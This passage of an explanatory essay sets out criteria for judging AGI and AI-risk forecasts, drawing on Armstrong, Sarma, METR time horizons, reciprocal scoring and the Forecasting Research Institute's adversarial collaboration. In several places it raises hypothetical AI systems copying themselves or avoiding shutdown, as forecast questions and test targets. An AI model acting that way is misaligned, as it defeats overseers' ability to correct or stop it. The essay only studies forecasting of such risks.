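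Armstrong and colleagues proposed most of these criteria in what they call a toolbox for judging AI predictions. Sarma and colleagues added the requirements for sensitivity tests and independent examination in a chapter of their RAND study on why nobody has validated forecasts of AGI. The rule for revisions comes from probability theory.

### Defining the event

Armstrong and colleagues first look for a statement that could turn out to be false, which can take some work. In 2006 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber predicted an "Omega point" around 2040, and readers had to study his paper to find out what would count as one. Stating a claim precisely also tends to make it narrower. The researcher Bruce Edmonds argued from a mathematical theorem that no intelligence can outperform every other in all circumstances. His argument still allows for a machine that beats every human in any situation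 a human will ever meet, so it doesn't rule out general AI, although it sounds as if it does.

A claim can stay ambiguous even after it is carefully restated as a prediction. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that a computer could answer questions in Chinese without understanding a word. His argument sets no limit on what computers can do, but Armstrong and colleagues extracted a prediction from the intuitions behind it, namely that an AI project using brain-like components is more likely to succeed than an equal project that only copies what minds do. In 2014 they thought it was too early to judge the prediction. It is still hard to judge because today's leading systems are neural networks, which borrow some ideas from the brain but run as software on ordinary chips.

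A definition can also work well while an event is far off and fail as it approaches. A twenty-year-old can plan for middle age without knowing exactly when it begins, but a group of 43-year-olds could disagree about whether they have reached it. AGI has become such a term. Sarma and colleagues point out that AI is much better at some things than others, so a system that beats people in 80% of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. A definition that requires AI to be able to do every task remains coherent, but the date then depends on the hardest task, which may matter little to the economy. Someone forecasting when machines could replace 99% of office workers may spend most of her time analyzing a few jobs that employers will keep for legal reasons.

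Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several abilities instead of a single threshold. It also helps to name in advance who will judge the outcome. The tournament question about whether Nick Bostrom will have said by 2030 that AGI exists is a crude example. It avoids the need to define AGI, but makes the answer depend on one man's opinion.

### Getting from evidence to a number

Readers who can see a forecaster's inputs can replace the ones they reject, as Crox did with Davidson's figures for algorithms. Armstrong and colleagues give another reason for stating inputs, drawing on the psychologist James Shanteau's work on experts. Experts tend to judge well when a task repeats, they get quick feedback and they can split the problem into parts. Someone forecasting when AGI will arrive has a unique task and no feedback, but can still split the problem. Experts also often do better by designing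 a simple formula and sticking to it than by judging each case afresh. The evidence for this comes from fields such as medicine, where researchers can compare the formulas' predictions with outcomes, so it supports writing down a model of AI progress but doesn't show that the model's dates are accurate.

Sarma and colleagues rate the robustness of the signals that forecasters use, giving high marks to trends in computing power and investment and low marks to specific dates. These ratings concern how consistent and independent the signals are, not how well they predict AGI. A forecaster could know exactly how much computation developers will have in 2030 and still have little idea what they will be able to build with it.

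A test can also become too easy to be informative. On MMLU, the test of academic subjects from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86% in 2023, close to human experts. Many leading models have since scored in the high 80s, so the test barely distinguishes between them. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* adds that nobody could have forecast how the AI systems of 2027 would score on tests hard enough to challenge them, because nobody had written those tests. METR's time horizon is appealing in large part because it measures difficulty in human working time, which makes different tests comparable.

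The result still depends on which tasks people choose. When METR revised its set of tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, while its estimate for the period since 2019 barely changed (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). For a forecast that starts from a 27-hour horizon, that change alone would bring the predicted date for the one-month task forward by about three months. Publishing both estimates lets readers see how much the choice of tasks affects the forecast.

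Armstrong and colleagues suggest asking whether a goal needs "grind" or "insight". A goal needs grind if people are confident that more effort and money will achieve it, and they can often predict how long that will take. It needs insight if somebody has to have a new idea first. As an example of insight, they asked in 2014 how anyone could predict when mathematicians would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a claim from 1859 about prime numbers.

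Large amounts of routine work may solve some problems that need insight, if machines can supply the ideas. But a forecaster who assumes this is true of AI research has to defend it as a separate premise, because a trend in computing power doesn't establish it.

### Something that could fail soon

If a forecast for 2060 has no implications for 2028, critics cannot test it for decades. Armstrong and colleagues therefore want forecasters to connect distant claims to near-term evidence, usually through intermediate milestones.

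In January 2026 a METR researcher predicted that the longest measured time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Within weeks, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, the researcher called the forecasts for software much too conservative. By November METR had measured about 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. If results on the old and new sets are comparable, the original forecast was better than the researcher later thought.

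*METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts that growth in time horizons will slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers spend a sizable share of their computation on reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts. Horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, and the doubling time METR reported in November, 3.6 months, is still tenfold growth a year. If growth has not slowed by the end of 2027, the explanation behind the prediction will look wrong.

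Milestones are useful only if the outcome would change somebody's mind. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about events that would shift their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight skilled forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their estimates of extinction risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

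The best questions are about events that have a fair chance of happening and would change people's beliefs a lot. Suppose Irene puts the risk of extinction at 1%. She sees a 10% chance that by 2030 an AI system will copy itself to avoid shutdown. That would raise her estimate to 5.5%, and its absence would lower it to 0.5%, so on average her estimate would move by 0.9 percentage points. An event that would raise her estimate to 50% but has only a 0.1% chance of happening would move it by about 0.1 points on average.

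Irene's two possible future estimates have to average to the one she holds today:

10% × 5.5% + 90% × 0.5% = 1%

If Irene expected her estimate to be higher next year, she should raise it now, so a forecaster's revisions must be able to go either way. They needn't go up as often as down, since Irene's estimate will probably fall slightly. But a forecaster who moves a date much earlier year after year was probably too slow to respond to the earlier evidence. Sarma and colleagues consider it a healthy sign that Daniel Kokotajlo moved his estimate from about 2027 to about 2030 during late 2025. He moved it earlier again in 2026.

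McCaslin and colleagues found that their questions resolving in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. One of the best was whether AI systems in some country will do serious administrative harm by 2030, such as freezing the assets of 1% of the population for over a year. The forecasters expected to learn 3.6% as much from the answer as from knowing for certain whether AI would cause extinction. The figure was only 0.27% for Kurzweil's 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on whether a computer would pass a carefully specified Turing test, in which it must convince judges in conversation that it is human, by 2029. The bet should have a clear winner, but the result would barely affect these forecasters' views on extinction.

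The factor of nine is a rough estimate because it comes from only eight raters. It also depends on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking in 2030 whether those people update as they said they would.

Conditional forecasts are another way to make a distant claim testable. For example, a forecaster can say what AI will be able to do in 2028 if spending on computation keeps growing at its current rate, and people can score the forecast if spending does grow that fast. But pairs of conditional forecasts can mislead anyone who reads them as estimates of a policy's effect, a problem that *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) illustrates with mask mandates.

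Suppose a severe epidemic wave and a mild one are equally likely, and would kill 400,000 and 200,000 people without a mandate. A mandate cuts deaths by 10% in either case, and the government imposes one in 80% of severe waves but only 20% of mild ones. The correct forecasts are then

with a mandate: 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 180,000 = 324,000 deaths

without a mandate: 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 200,000 = 240,000 deaths

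Anyone who read the difference as the mandate's effect would conclude that the mandate causes 84,000 deaths. Forecasts about AI have the same problem, since governments are more likely to restrict a technology that already looks dangerous. Karger and colleagues instead ask forecasters to imagine that the government imposes the policy immediately and nothing else changes. This removes the confusion, but if the government doesn't impose the policy, nobody will learn what its effect would have been.

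### When there is no record to consult

The most direct evidence for a forecasting method is its track record, but building one takes time. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes about 100 separate questions to distinguish skill from luck. AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can build such a record by forecasting its arrival.

Even a good track record can be hard to interpret, because forecasts can affect what they predict. Chipmakers used Moore's law to plan their research and investment, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The law held partly because the industry coordinated around it. Forecasts of AGI also attract money and talent, which could make predictions of early dates more accurate.

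The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions that would not resolve in time. In the method's original form, each forecaster earns a prize for predicting the median answer of a separate skilled group. If everyone expects the others to search for the truth, the best strategy is to search for it too. But other strategies can also be stable. Three forecasters who win a prize only if they give the same number for deaths from pandemics over the next century might all answer zero, or 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, anyone who alone changed their answer would lose the prize. Karger and colleagues think the problem disappears if everyone knows that at least one participant will work to find the true answer.

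They tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who in June 2021 predicted ten quantities for the end of the month, including Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes for accuracy, another for matching a panel of superforecasters, and a third could win prizes only by random draw. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the matching group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

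So reciprocal scoring can motivate people about as well as ordinary scoring does. However, the superforecasters whose answers others had to predict in the study were competing for accuracy prizes on questions that would resolve within weeks, so they had a direct reason to get the outcomes right. Forecasters asked about 2100 can't be paid for accuracy, so both sides would be predicting the answers of people who lack that incentive.

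In the summer of 2020, Karger and colleagues also asked two teams of proven forecasters to predict US Covid deaths as things stood and under 13 policies or combinations of policies. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies by lives saved in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined median forecast for total deaths in 2020, recorded in early August, was 280,000. The actual number was about 379,000, 35% higher.

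Simple algebra shows why close agreement is compatible with such a miss. Let T be the true answer, b an error that both teams share, and a and c the errors that each team makes separately:

first team's forecast − second team's forecast = (T + b + a) − (T + b + c) = a − c

The shared error, b, cancels when forecasts are compared, so agreement shows only that the separate errors are similar, and most likely small. This suggests that another skilled team with the same public evidence would reach much the same answer. But agreement gives no information about b, which could come from an assumption that every expert makes.

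Later research gave the policy rankings mixed support. The forecasters expected a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people to have little effect, and a study of 114 European regions found that limits on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. They ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the best single policy, but several studies found only weak evidence for such orders, although governments often applied them less strictly than the forecasters assumed. In an anonymous survey after the forecasting, seven of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact beliefs.

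### Opponents who look for a test

Adversarial collaboration starts from disagreement, unlike reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for agreeing. Mellers, Yuan and colleagues describe it in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* as scientists with opposing views jointly designing decisive tests. The best-known example in this field is the Forecasting Research Institute's search for questions that divide people worried about AI risk from sceptics.

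The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an eight-week project in spring 2023 that included both sceptics and people worried about the risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, and many participants said the project's arguments were not the reason for their changes. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

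Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. They disagreed about how quickly AI would change the world. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. The groups' extinction figures differ by a factor of more than 150, so reporting only those would have hidden how much the groups agreed on.

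The collaboration also identified evidence that could matter to both sides. One of the strongest questions was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said real demonstrations would shift their views.

Agreement between the groups would not have shown that they were right. The Forecasting Research Institute found that one of the most informative questions for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. People who take their views partly from one another can shift together without learning anything new about AI. The groups' persistent disagreement does show that at least one of them misjudged the evidence, because their answers were so far apart.

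A reader commenting on the institute's summary thought the result counted against the worried group. He wrote that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, it probably isn't good enough to overcome the poor record of long arguments about the future. He added that AI safety researchers have a motive to believe their work is among the most important in history, whereas superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. But superforecasters have a stake too, since they earned their reputations largely on questions where things went on as before.

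Few people know enough to examine an AI forecast and have no stake in the answer, so it may be more realistic to look for examiners with opposing interests. Forecasters should at least disclose the interests involved. Sarma and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI paid for a mathematics test called FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its model's score. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that readers who worry about their own biases imagine the forecast came from the Archbishop of Canterbury, Warren Buffett or the Unabomber, and see whether it becomes more or less convincing.

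Examiners may also need to check what the cited source itself relied on. Sarma and colleagues used language models to draft most of their text, while people directed and checked the work. Their chapter on validation repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts' predicted dates for AI were indistinguishable from other people's. The quotation is accurate, but the finding came from the spreadsheet mistake that Katja Grace caught. Nobody could have found that mistake by comparing the quotation with the original paper.

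Sarma and colleagues also write that independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce influential forecasting models or find their errors. This is somewhat too pessimistic, since Crox compared Davidson's inputs with later data, titotal critiqued the curve in *AI 2027* in detail, and ErnestScribbler reran METR's analysis. All three used material the forecasters had published.

### Five forecasts compared

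The table applies the criteria to four forecasts discussed earlier and to a bare statement such as Lina Khan's 15% chance of doom.

| Criterion | Kurzweil's Singularity in 2045 | Davidson's prior | Cotra's anchors | Time-horizon trend | Extinction percentage with no derivation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear outcome and date | Clear date, vague event | Clear date, AGI hard to verify | Clear date, hard to verify | Yes | Often no date |
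| Traceable to inputs | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measured inputs | Computing trends only | Few | Spending and prices, but not the requirement | Yes, on unusual tasks | None |
| Near-term test | Human-level AI by 2029 | Very weak | Growth of each input | New models every few months | None |
| Sensitivity shown | Little | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |
| Record on comparable questions | Mixed | None when published | Algorithms far too slow | Short, and too slow | None |
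| Revisions by a rule | Same date for two decades | Yes | Partly by judgement | Yes | No |
| Examined by critics | Yes, with little support | By reviewers | Yes | Yes | Nothing to examine |

Some criteria matter more than others depending on the purpose, so it would be a mistake to judge a forecast by counting how many it meets. Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI in 2029, for example, has a near-term test, but passing it would mainly support his extrapolation of computing trends and do little to support his law of accelerating returns. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that people should trust his model of computing more than his judgement, partly because he graded his own predictions far more generously than their volunteers did.

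Davidson's prior is the hardest to classify. Readers can reproduce every step and change every choice, yet the most important input is a judgement about what kind of project AGI resembles. His formula is also hard to test, since another year without AGI would favour his central forecast over a rival forecast of 5% a year by a ratio of only 1.05. The prior is best treated as a clearly stated judgement, which people can use until they have better evidence.

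When a forecaster gives a percentage without a derivation, readers can't tell whether she has good reasons for it or chose a number that felt worrying enough. The percentage may still be correct, and a strong forecasting record on similar questions would make it more credible. Without such a record, the most useful response is to ask her for the steps behind the number. Carlsmith, for example, breaks his forecast into six premises. His inputs are still judgements, but critics can say which ones they reject.

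### Does this favour whatever is easy to measure?

The time-horizon trend does best in the table partly because METR can measure how long a software task takes people, while nobody can measure how close a society is to transformation. Even a good benchmark can mislead. Lewis points out that for a task such as making a scientific breakthrough, occasional success could be transformative, so a small rise in a score might matter enormously or hardly at all.

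Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure, from the trend in METR's data, that AI will complete one-month tasks by 2028. She thinks the chance that such systems would transform the economy within five years is between 10% and 80%. Her overall probability is then between 9% and 72%, and almost all the uncertainty comes from the second step, which nobody has measured. If she described her conclusion as based on METR's data, she would overstate its support, because the data support only the first step. The criteria have to apply to every step that greatly affects the answer.

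Poor grounding is not evidence of a low probability. A forecast of extinction does badly on these criteria because the event has no precedent and its causes are hard to measure, which would be true whether the risk was high or low. The better response is to measure what one can, such as whether AI systems try to avoid shutdown in tests.

The criteria would not have settled the dispute between the Dartmouth organisers and Hubert Dreyfus either. Armstrong and colleagues found that every reasonable measure favoured the organisers. But the organisers' record came from mathematical problems, and they assumed that similar methods would work for language. They also never tested their assumption that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary for intelligence. They had to assume this because they expected intelligence from machines like the IBM 701, which one of them had designed and which had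 73,728 bits of memory.

Dreyfus had no background in AI and compared the field to alchemy, but he correctly predicted that computers would struggle with ambiguous language and that the optimism of 1965 would fade. He went too far when he wrote that "the boundary may be near" for digital computers. A careful reader in 1965 would have found weaknesses on both sides. She could have given Dreyfus's objections some weight and watched whether programs began to handle ambiguous sentences.

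### Well grounded and wrong

A forecast can meet every criterion and still be badly wrong. If a forecaster gives a 90% probability to each of ten unrelated events, on average one of them should fail to happen, however good her methods are. Larger failures occur when the world changes in a way the evidence didn't reveal. For example, if time horizons level off just short of one month, METR's extrapolation will be wrong even though critics have checked the measurements and the arithmetic.

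The Covid tournament came close to meeting the standards for a well-grounded forecast. Forecasters with excellent records predicted the number of deaths in a calendar year, using evidence that included daily official figures. They gave ranges as well as medians, revised their answers several times and worked in two independent teams. Their median forecast for American deaths in 2021 was about 110,000. Karger and colleagues report that just under 317,000 people had died that year by 29 September. Because the forecasters had committed to a number and a date, the researchers could publish the size of the error in the same paper as the forecast.
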